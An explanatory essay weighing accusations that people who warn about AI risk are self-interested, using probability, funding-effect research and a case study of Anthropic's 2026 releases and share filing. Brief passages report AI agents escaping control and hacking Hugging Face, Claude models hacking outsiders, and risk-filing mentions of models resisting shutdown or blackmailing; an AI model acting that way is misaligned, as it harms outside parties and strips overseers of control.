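# Accusations of self-interest against people who warn about AI risk, and the comparison with nuclear and fusion promises

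## What are AI risk advocates accused of, and by whom?

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Grace and colleagues used a similar phrase in their survey of AI researchers, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten). An AI risk advocate is anyone who argues in public that this risk is serious, whether they work for a company, for a funded organisation or independently. Critics often respond by pointing to what advocates, or their employers and funders, stand to gain.

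Several organisations recur in this dispute. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic receives much of the criticism because former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 with safety as its stated mission, and because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now argues for slowing the technology it sells. The Center for AI Safety is a non-profit that does research and advocacy. METR, another non-profit, tests what frontier models can do and investigates incidents, and Amodei has named it as the kind of outside evaluator that should work inside AI companies. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, and its donors pay for much of the work on AI risk. The best-known grant-maker is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which gets most of its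 money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* explains that the movement came to focus on AI by reasoning that if future people matter as much as present ones, even a small chance of global catastrophe can outweigh harms already under way.

### From one sentence in 2023 to the autumn of 2026

The present dispute took shape on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and academics from about a dozen fields. Meta's leaders did not sign. DW's *Top AI executives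 warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported the same day that, according to its preamble, the statement was meant to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks. A law professor who counted some signatories as mentors and friends replied in Undark that most of them were probably sincere, and that there were almost certainly other motives behind the statement as well.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. Independent researchers reported in late August that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack, as The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* recounts. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models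 more slowly. *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* (Goble, 2026) reports that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, backed stronger guardrails or a slower pace, and that President Trump rejected the push. Anthropic went public in November. Less than two weeks later, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei published a second essay, which proposed five principles for legislation and disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

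### Four accusations

Accusers tend to make several charges at once. An early article in The Nation made most of them in a few lines, arguing that talk of extinction was a sleight of hand that shifted the debate, and that it served to sell products, dictate the terms of regulation and protect incumbents. The charges are worth separating because different evidence would support each one.

The first accusation is that the warnings are advertising, since a warning that a product could end civilisation is also a claim that it is extraordinarily powerful. Alexander, who rejects the charge, summarises the accusers' reasoning as the idea that an AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough to do a company's office work. The New Republic makes the charge in the title of its article *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, and the investor Michael Burry, whom Goble quotes, dismissed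 the warnings of September 2026 as "hype and puffery". O'Sullivan connects the warnings to company valuations, since investors may stop asking for ordinary profits once they believe that a firm is building humanity's last invention.

If the accusation is right, warnings should cluster before product launches and share sales, and they should bring in money from investors and customers. People with nothing to sell should be much less worried than people with something to sell. Companies should also stop issuing warnings once these start to scare off customers or lead to laws that reduce their revenue. Timing is probably the weakest of these tests, because an honest executive would also speak up when a stronger model appears.

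Another accusation is that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI already causes. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this charge in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that follows automated decision-making in Europe. He contrasts the tobacco executives of 1953, who responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, with AI executives, who he says point past the harm their companies already cause to a larger one in the future. His evidence is mostly a sequence of events. American and European official papers from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the language of the extinction statement and praised voluntary rules, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

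If talk of extinction distracts from present harms, attention to discrimination, surveillance and working conditions should shrink as attention to extinction grows. Companies should also bring up the distant future when they fight rules about the present, and risk advocates should be indifferent or hostile to such rules. The sequence of events Kayser-Bril describes fits this account, but it would look much the same if ordinary lobbying had weakened the Act and von der Leyen had merely picked up a phrase. He also attributes the 2023 statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, although a non-profit published it and many academics signed it. AlgorithmWatch has also published a milder version of the argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks are serious but object to extreme views of AI as either a saviour or an existential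 threat, because they think the weak analysis behind these views undermines governance.

Regulatory capture is regulation that comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Critics suspect that the rules proposed to reduce AI risk would do this. If audits, licences and risk reports cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, a rule that OpenAI can easily afford can put a newcomer out of business. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are in a worse position because they cannot supervise their models after release. Townhall's *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026) concludes that sweeping rules could make open development "effectively impossible". Amodei lists regulatory capture, along with hype and "doomerism", among the accusations that Anthropic's advocacy has attracted.

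If regulatory capture is happening, companies should favour rules with high fixed costs and resist rules that fall only on the largest developers, and their smaller rivals should end up carrying most of the burden. Goble, who thinks a real danger and a commercial advantage can coexist, asks who could afford to comply with a proposed rule and who could not. One can begin to answer that question from the text of a bill, without guessing at anyone's motives.

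The charges of distraction and regulatory capture are hard to reconcile. Kayser-Bril thinks talk of extinction helps companies escape regulation, while Townhall's columnist thinks it helps them obtain it. Both could be right if a company used the talk to weaken a discrimination law in one capital and to promote a licensing scheme in another. But anyone who makes both charges should explain which rules the company wants and which it fears. O'Sullivan faces this problem because he writes that the executives' pose as humanity's guardians requires minimal regulation, but also complains that an American executive order placed its most forceful obligations on the largest models, which those executives build.

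The remaining accusation is that advocates repeat what their funders or friends want to hear. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on non-profits and grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that this money created a pipeline into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. A day after Amodei's second essay, HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) alleged that the regulation he proposes would depend on institutions controlled by Anthropic, its investors, its founders' personal circle and effective altruists. An article in Fast Company Middle East suggested a reputational motive as well, since the alarm over ChatGPT gave effective altruism a chance to regain some of the standing it lost when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of its prominent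 donor Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed.

This accusation could be true without anyone lying, and the Fast Company article acknowledges that most effective altruists are sincerely alarmed. If it is true, worry about AI risk would be more common among people with grants and friendships tied to the cause than among researchers with neither. Funded groups would also be less critical of companies in which their donors hold shares, and grantees who concluded that the risk is small would lose support. Even a close match between funding and opinion could result from either selection, in which funders choose people who already agree, or influence, in which the funding changes what people say.

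### Accusers who agree on little else

Critics of corporate power on the left made several of these charges early. Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a scientific paper, is among the most prominent. In an interview reported in Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she objected that talk of future autonomous machines leaves discrimination and the concentration of power in the background. In *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın*, the Turkish translation of their MIT Technology Review article, Gebru and Bender go further. They deny that sound science or engineering practice supports claims of an emerging dangerous superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at every kind of mental work), and they attribute the hacking incidents of 2026 to OpenAI's neglect of basic security.

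Officials and business leaders who want faster development have a similar suspicion. Vice President JD Vance, in IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026), asked why leading AI companies want the government to regulate them, though he also called for rules that address the risks while keeping the United States ahead of China. The Dossier, a publication hostile to the safety movement, reports that he likened the campaign to a "Trojan horse", and itself calls the plan a cartel. It also reports that Jensen Huang called the warnings "made up". Huang has an obvious interest of his own, since his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that frontier developers depend on.

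Defenders of open-weight models overlap with that camp but have a separate complaint, that rules written for a few large companies would outlaw their way of working. The Townhall column is one example. The Dossier mentions another, in which Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Salesforce joined others in warning Congress against blanket restrictions on open-weight frontier models. Not everyone on this side questions the motives of people who warn about AI risk. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier that Amodei wants to pace, but he still preferred pacing to a pause.

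Other critics think that the danger is real and that Anthropic adds to it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that the company is racing to superintelligence while claiming to lead a "race to the top" in safety, and that it draws its rivals into both races. *What just happened?*, a post by a critic within the alignment community (researchers who try to make AI systems act as people intend), describes how the community's work helped three companies push towards human-level AI "under the banner of safety". Coxon's resignation is another example of this kind of criticism.

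These camps do not corroborate one another. Gebru and Bender suspect the companies of inventing a danger, while Mowshowitz suspects one of them of underplaying it, so evidence for his complaint would count against theirs. Not all accusers allege bad faith. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* grants that most of the people it attacks are sincere. Views have also changed over time. The writer Jasmine Sun said on ChinaTalk that the left had long seen safety advocates as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies, but that this distrust eased in 2026. By September, The Nation, which had once published the marketing charge, was attacking people who deny the risk.

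### The comparison with fusion

A second argument concerns precedent rather than the speaker. Cole Donovan, a former White House science official and by his own account a longtime proponent of fusion energy, made it in December 2025. Forecasts of fusion power, which would release energy by joining light atomic nuclei, have failed since the 1950s. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, sees the same elements in claims about superintelligence: a technological revolution, a breakthrough close at hand, and a utopia "just one round of investment away". He thinks such promises do damage even where the technology is worth having, because money and talent move from hard engineering problems to quick wins.

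Donovan rates AI below fusion in one respect, because fusion researchers know what they are aiming for, while he sees no agreed way to measure a superintelligence. He also doubts that a missed deadline would resolve much, since by then governments may have cut climate monitoring, education and clean energy because of the promise of superintelligence.

Donovan's comparison targets people who promise benefits, so applying it to people who warn takes a further step. Many advocates share the promoters' premise that very powerful AI may arrive soon. A long record of premature promises counts against that premise, and so against the urgency of the warning, but much less against the claim that such an AI would be dangerous whenever it came. O'Sullivan explicitly connects the promises to the warnings. He says researchers have forecast human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the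 twentieth century, and he thinks the moving date is near enough to justify investment and far enough away to put off accountability.

Donovan and O'Sullivan both move from failed forecasts to the forecasters' motives. The two arguments are related because each lets a listener discount a claim without examining its content, based either on who makes it or on how a reference class, a set of similar past cases, turned out. That is sensible when the content is hard to judge, as it is here for nearly everyone. As Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* points out, the drawback is that stories about corporate conspiracies have overshadowed careful study of the risk itself. Its two authors, who have spent much of their careers on disputes over nuclear power and climate, also rely on precedent when they argue that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit.

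## When does a speaker's interest count against a claim?

A listener who dismisses a warning because the speaker profits from it may be committing the genetic fallacy, which is treating a claim as false because of where it came from. In one version, the circumstantial ad hominem, the critic points to what the speaker stands to gain and ignores the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of an industrialist whose studies show that his factory's pollution is within the law. He benefits if people believe the studies, but they may still be sound.

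The rule against judging a claim by its origin goes back at least to 1938, when the philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated how a person arrives at an idea from the reasons that justify it. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) recounts this history and cites a suggestion that Reichenbach wanted to rule out any distinction between "Jewish" and "Aryan" science. Ward still thinks origins can be relevant. He borrows the example of a driver who comes to believe that the car needs servicing after hearing a clunking noise, which is both the cause of the belief and good evidence for it. Similarly, an engineer who starts to worry about AI after watching a model deceive its testers has a better reason than one who starts to worry after a job offer.

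In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Hitchcock argues that people who allege bias hardly ever commit a fallacy, because they rarely claim to have refuted anything. He describes a 2005 lecture in which a cloud physicist said that almost all critics of climate predictions had backers with much to lose. When Hitchcock asked what he had meant, the physicist agreed that he wanted people to scrutinise the critics' arguments. Hitchcock considers that legitimate, although it would be a mistake to treat the bias as proof that the critics were wrong. Vice President Vance's question about why AI companies want regulation is legitimate by this standard, but critics who call the danger "hype" also need to give a reason to think that it is small.

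Hitchcock treats charges of hypocrisy in much the same way. A speaker accused of hypocrisy can reasonably be expected to explain the mismatch between their words and deeds. Anthropic therefore owes its critics an explanation of why it builds a technology it calls dangerous. If the explanation is poor, listeners may doubt that the company believes its own warnings, but the technology could still be dangerous.

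### Arguments and testimony

Interest matters most when the speaker offers no argument to examine. In one of Hitchcock's cases, Brigitte Bardot called for an end to Canada's seal hunt, and a fur industry official responded in a letter to a newspaper that French courts had repeatedly found her guilty of inciting hatred. Hitchcock defends the letter as relevant because the press had reported no arguments from Bardot, only an appeal that drew attention mainly because she was famous. He also defends the reader who replied that the official had profits to protect. Both letters were about how far to trust a person, and readers had little else to judge by.

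When a speaker gives an argument, a listener can check it without trusting anyone. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) restates the distraction accusation as explicit premises and then disputes them. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. This affiliation doesn't affect whether the conclusion follows from the premises, which any reader can work out. It matters a little more for the paper's claim that there is no evidence that talk of existential risk increased investment in AI, because readers have to trust that the authors looked properly.

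Much of what outsiders hear about AI risk is closer to testimony. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This was a small pilot in which one person did all the coding, and given his margin of error, the true rate could be as high as about 28%. Even so, a reader who can't repeat an experiment will often have only the authors' word for it. Nobody can yet run an experiment to check a forecast about systems that don't exist.

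### How much a motive should change a listener's mind

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford think the strength of an argument depends on its content and on what the listener already believes, so an appeal to someone's motives can be strong in one case and worthless in another. They use probability to tell the cases apart. For testimony, the useful quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely a speaker is to make a claim if it is true than if it is false.

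Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real before anyone warns about it. The table shows how a warning from each of four speakers should change that estimate. All the numbers are invented.

| Who warns | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with no stake | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 50% |
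| Expert who gains by warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | about 27% |
| Someone who warns regardless | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Expert who loses by warning | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | about 71% |

The percentages come from a hypothetical set of 100 such claims, 20 of them true. The expert with no stake warns about 16 of the true claims and 16 of the false ones, so half of the warnings are right. The expert who gains by warning warns about 18 true claims and 48 false ones, so 18 of 66 warnings, or about 27%, are right. The expert who loses by warning warns about only 10 true claims and 4 false ones, so 10 of 14 warnings, or about 71%, are right.

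A motive can therefore make a person's testimony worthless as evidence, but it doesn't by itself make the claim less likely than it was before they spoke. The probability would fall below 20% only if the speaker were more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is one, and wanting money or attention doesn't usually have that effect. People can easily get this wrong because they often learn about the motive late. A listener who thought the expert was disinterested will have moved from 20% to 50%, and should drop to about 27% after learning that the expert owns shares. The drop feels like evidence against the danger, but it only corrects for the extra weight the listener had given the warning.

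An accusation of self-interest is mostly a claim about how likely the speaker would be to give the warning even if there were no danger. Nobody can look up this probability, so an accuser who thinks it is close to 1 should be able to give evidence, such as false alarms the same person has raised before.

A speaker's interest also affects how much their silence or reassurance should count. In the invented example, silence from the expert with no stake lowers the probability of danger from 20% to about 6%. Silence from the expert who loses by warning lowers it only to about 12%, because that person keeps quiet about half of the real dangers. Reassurance from someone who would give it whether or not the danger was real leaves the probability at 20%. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, makes this kind of complaint about people who dismiss the risk, arguing that researchers and executives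 whose careers and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development can't judge its dangers impartially.

### Several speakers with one funder

If three experts with no stake examine the evidence separately and all warn, their likelihood ratios multiply. In the invented example, the combined ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises the probability from 20% to about 94%. If two of them are only repeating the third, the ratio is still 4 and the probability is 50%. For experts who share a funder, the ratio usually falls between these two, because the same pressure or mistake could affect all of them. Shared teachers, employers and friends can have the same effect, both on people who warn about the risk and on people who dismiss it.

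The tobacco industry provides an extreme case. In the 1980s the International Advertising Association published two versions of a report, edited by a marketing professor, which concluded that bans on tobacco advertising had not significantly reduced smoking. Opponents of restrictions cited the report widely. Davis (2008), in *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans*, used industry documents and court testimony to show that British American Tobacco had written it. The American manufacturers' trade association had also helped arrange for the professor to present the findings to Congress. A member of Congress who treated the advertisers, the professor and the industry as independent sources would have been mistaken.

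Most cases are less blatant. In those, it matters whether the funder picked people who already agreed (selection) or the money changed what they said (influence).

A donor might read the work of a hundred researchers and give grants to the ten who worry most about AI. Each of the ten may have reached that view honestly, and each opinion deserves as much weight as it did before the grant. But their agreement is very weak evidence, because the donor could have found ten worried researchers even if the other ninety thought the worry absurd. A listener needs to hear from the ninety as well. Selection also changes the public debate without changing anyone's mind, since people with grants to write about a subject will write more about it than people who work on something else. If the grants made the ten researchers worried, their individual opinions deserve less weight too.

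To tell which of these happened, we need evidence beyond a list of grants, such as statements made before the funding or records of what the funder asked for. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* provides evidence of influence. The cigarette maker RJR was extensively involved in designing and running a study of second-hand smoke, and the researchers never clearly disclosed its role. They combined workplaces that restricted smoking with those that did not, so exposure at work looked low compared with exposure at home. The industry could then cite the result to oppose indoor smoking restrictions.

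### The funding effect in medicine and tobacco research

The funding effect is the measured tendency of sponsored studies to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor. Most of the evidence comes from medicine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most trial reports there declare who funded them, and that trials in the same area are often similar enough to compare.

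In 2017 Lundh and four colleagues pooled this research in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which covers 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the drug or device worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). At the first ratio, if 60 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 out of 100 sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They found no clear difference in reported harms, but only four papers had looked at these.

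Careless methods don't seem to explain the gap. The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks, and better on blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their results less often. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) mentions other ways a sponsor can affect a study, including the choice of question and "spin" in the write-up. Selection could also explain some of the gap, if companies mostly pay to test drugs they already expect to work.

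More recent trials show a similar pattern. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of the trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's treatment, against about 80% of those with mixed funding. But the effect doesn't always appear in the data. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that animal experiments on statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs, showed larger benefits when they had no industry money. Industry-sponsored papers still had favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), though that difference could be due to chance.

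The gap between sponsored studies and other studies may be wider where authors have more room for judgement. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reported that every company-sponsored study found the sponsor's statin to be good value. Among the reviews of artificial sweeteners in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, three of the four sponsored by the sweetener industry reached favourable results, compared with one of the other 23. Four sponsored reviews are too few to show how large the difference is.

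In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, authors with tobacco industry links were "88 times more likely" to conclude that passive smoking was harmless. This is best read as a ratio of odds, which makes large differences look larger. If nine in ten authors with industry links had reached that conclusion, a ratio of 88 would mean that about one in eleven of the others had too. Three quarters of the reviews did not disclose their funding, so an ordinary reader could not have made the comparison. Bero is also an author of the Cochrane review, so the two findings are not entirely independent.

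None of these numbers applies directly to an argument about AI. Cochrane's 1.27 compares sponsored studies with other studies. A likelihood ratio compares how likely a speaker is to make a claim when it is true with how likely the same speaker is to make it when it is false, and the review does not measure that.

The interests differ as well. A drug company earns more when a trial favours its drug. A philanthropist who funds research on AI risk doesn't normally sell anything that becomes more valuable when a grantee finds AI dangerous, though donors can own shares in AI companies and can be attached to their convictions. The studies of drugs and tobacco also concern sponsors who wanted their products to look effective or safe. Kayser-Bril compares AI executives who warn of catastrophe with tobacco executives, and Yampolskiy makes the same comparison for people in the industry who deny the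 danger. It fits denial more easily, since a critic who applies it to warnings has to show how a company gains from calling its own product dangerous.

Researchers can compare patient outcomes in a sponsored drug trial with those in an independent trial of the same drug, but a forecast of human extinction has no such outcomes to compare. If funded forecasters were far more worried than unfunded ones, the gap would be a good reason to look for bias, but it would not show which group was mistaken.

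### Five questions to ask about an accusation

1. Is the interest real? The accuser should be able to say what the speaker gains, from whom and roughly how much. Shares in an AI company are a clear conflict of interest, while a friendship with someone who owns shares is a much weaker one.

2. Which way does it point? The same warning can attract investors and invite regulation that costs the company money. If a critic would put both a warning and a reassurance from the same company down to greed, then greed doesn't explain either of them.

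3. Did the speaker's statements change when the interest did? A warning that is older than the grant or the job suggests selection. A change of view soon after the money arrives suggests influence, unless important new evidence appeared at the same time. People who leave are informative too. If someone gives up a salary and goes on issuing the same warning, the salary probably didn't produce it.

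4. Do people without the interest agree? Their agreement counts for more if they studied the evidence themselves and did not simply sign a statement that someone else had written.

5. Can anyone check the claim directly? An outside evaluator can repeat a company's safety test, and after that it hardly matters why the company published the result. Nobody can do this with a forecast of extinction, so listeners have to rely more on what they know about the forecaster.

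## Does talk of catastrophe help AI companies sell products and raise money?

Buyers find it hard to judge what an AI model can do, and they distrust a vendor's praise of its own product. They may listen more closely to a vendor who sounds worried. A model that can break into a bank's computers can probably also find the faults in the bank's software, so an executive who warns about the first ability also advertises the second. This is the most plausible version of the charge that warnings serve as advertising, because it can be true even if the danger is real and the executive is sincere.

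Critics add that AI companies tend to raise money after issuing warnings. In May 2026 Anthropic's research arm published plans for coping with a possible "intelligence explosion", and The New Republic remarked that companies like Anthropic regularly issue such warnings and then take in tens of billions of dollars. That is true, but a warning on almost any date would have fallen close to a launch or a funding round. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June, according to the accounts Mowshowitz reviewed, and during 2026 it released Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, among other models.

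### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic offered a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited set of partners. The company said this was because the model was unusually good at cyberattacks and defenders should have it first.

Some critics saw Anthropic's release of its model as a sales technique. cablepull's *Open Letter* (2026), from the computer security community, complained of "AI theater" and objected that Anthropic claimed to have built an existential threat and then handed it to the most powerful corporations on the planet. CounterPunch's *Putting the Calamity Makers in Charge* (2026) warned about companies that win praise for fixing harm their own software causes. The release did work like a good advertisement in some ways, because Anthropic made the model scarce and few outsiders could check its claims.

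Amodei has since argued that the decision lost money. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, reprints his long reply to Nathan Calvin, whose job is to scrutinise AI companies. In it, Amodei says Anthropic had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards. He thinks it would have been "much more economically rational" to sell to everyone at once, and that the wait probably used up a good part of a lead of several months. He has an obvious interest in describing the decision this way, but anyone could see that the company turned away customers between April and June. The delay may have cost less than he suggests if Anthropic was short of computing power anyway, and it lists such a shortage among its business risks.

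Later events make it hard to argue that the danger was invented, though they don't confirm what Anthropic said about this model. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Claude models also hacked outsiders, and Anthropic wrote to Congress that these incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Calvin included the letter in a list of complaints about Anthropic, and the company later walked the letter back. A company that sold its models by frightening people could have used a real break-in to show how dangerous they were, but Anthropic tried to reassure Congress.

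Outside testing would settle more than arguing about motives, and the critics' complaint is still reasonable on this point. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* mentions a Financial Times report that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, did not get access to a later model, Mythos 5.1, before its release. A government spokesperson replied that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic.

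### What the leaders said before they had companies to promote

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander has collected early statements by three company leaders, which help show whether the warnings came before the commercial interest.

Amodei's record is the clearest. In October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, he debated strategy towards superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about it. In July 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he mainly worked on safety and hoped that competing organisations could be made to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley later told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise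 more money and win.

According to Alexander, Elon Musk had no business ventures in AI when he called it "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. He then pledged $10 million to AI safety research, so at that stage his concern was costing him money.

Altman's motives are harder to judge. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The same post said that regulation should ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Someone about to found a laboratory that he counted among the good guys would have benefited if people believed this, but someone who was frightened and wanted to do something about the threat could naturally have written the same thing.

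These statements are good evidence that the three men did not make up the fear to sell products, but weaker evidence about what they say now. Someone can sincerely hold a belief for ten years and still choose to publicise it when doing so is profitable. There is also a selection effect, because people who expect AI to become powerful enough to threaten humanity have an unusually strong reason to start an AI company.

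The statements from the middle years are more direct evidence against the charge. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* follows Altman's language as OpenAI grew. In May 2023 he signed the extinction statement. That November he told an interviewer that he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct" and expected "the best world ever". His September 2024 essay on the coming age of AI did not mention extinction, and the only drawback it named was disruption to the job market. In October 2024 Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". Both men moved away from talk of catastrophe when they had the most to sell, which would be a strange choice if such talk sold products.

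Obsolete's explanation is that growth brought investors, lawyers and regulators, which made it riskier to talk frankly about extinction, though it allows that the two men may simply have changed their minds. It notes that in late 2024 Musk was the only current leader of a very large technology company to say outright that AI could wipe people out. Altman later went further and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* found this hard to accept from someone who had spent a decade talking about AI in existential terms, and who did so again in the post that called for calm.

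Talk of catastrophe grew again in September 2026, this time ahead of a share sale. Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus. Amodei's first essay on slowing down appeared on 12 September, six weeks before the public filing, and an accuser can fairly point to that timing. But the essay came two months after the Hugging Face attack and three days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation in a post that, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*, soon passed 170 million views. By then a chief executive who said nothing would have looked evasive. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had already confirmed that the company believes AI could cause extinction, and had put his own estimate of the chance above 10% within a decade.

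People who follow share sales saw talk of catastrophe as a risk for the companies, not a marketing opportunity. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published the day after Coxon's post, called the possible end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and raised the question of how the companies' lawyers would word it.

Mowshowitz raises a different objection to the advertising charge in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risk, released interviews with people from AI companies, mostly former employees, about their personal views on extinction. He says companies discourage current staff from discussing the subject, mostly through cultural pressure but sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. This counts against the advertising charge, because a company that wanted the public to hear about extinction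 would have reason to let its employees talk. But the discouragement isn't absolute, as Hubinger's public estimate shows, and a company might prefer to leave even a useful message to its chief executive.

### The share sale

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a document called an S-1, which describes its business and the risks it faces. Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October 2026. Of its 335 pages, 93 are about risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counted 38 such pages out of more than 250 in the filing of SpaceX, which also develops AI models.

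In the risk section of its IPO filing, Anthropic writes that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if someone misuses or weaponises it, or if it replicates or acts with great autonomy. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also mentions models that might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail to avoid it. Anthropic doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover the damage from a catastrophic incident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the listed risks also include the Pentagon and Amodei's own reputation.

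None of this is strong evidence about whether Anthropic's leaders believe the warnings. Companies going public commonly list every risk their lawyers can think of, since investors can sue over an omission. Anthropic would probably have included a sentence about existential risk whether or not its executives took the risk seriously, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

In a letter to prospective shareholders, Anthropic's founders wrote that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", and that they had started the company largely to secure the benefits and avoid the dangers. Boston 25 News concluded that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways the company's main selling point. But Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic was playing the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company with a grand mission.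 He found that existential risk came up briefly and only in the passive voice.

Recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build their own successors, makes the two readings easier to reconcile because Anthropic presents it to investors as both an advantage and a hazard. The company told them about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and Mint reports that by September Claude accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions. Mowshowitz considers this the core of the business plan, because Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed at this. But in the risk section, Anthropic warns that models could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", or improve too fast for the company to evaluate them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors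 to pay for a race to more autonomous AI while acknowledging that safety might not keep up.

The critics are right that Anthropic sells a dangerous capability, but the filing gives much less support to the idea that the danger is its selling point. Anthropic included the speed of improvement in its pitch and listed catastrophe among the liabilities, as any other company would have.

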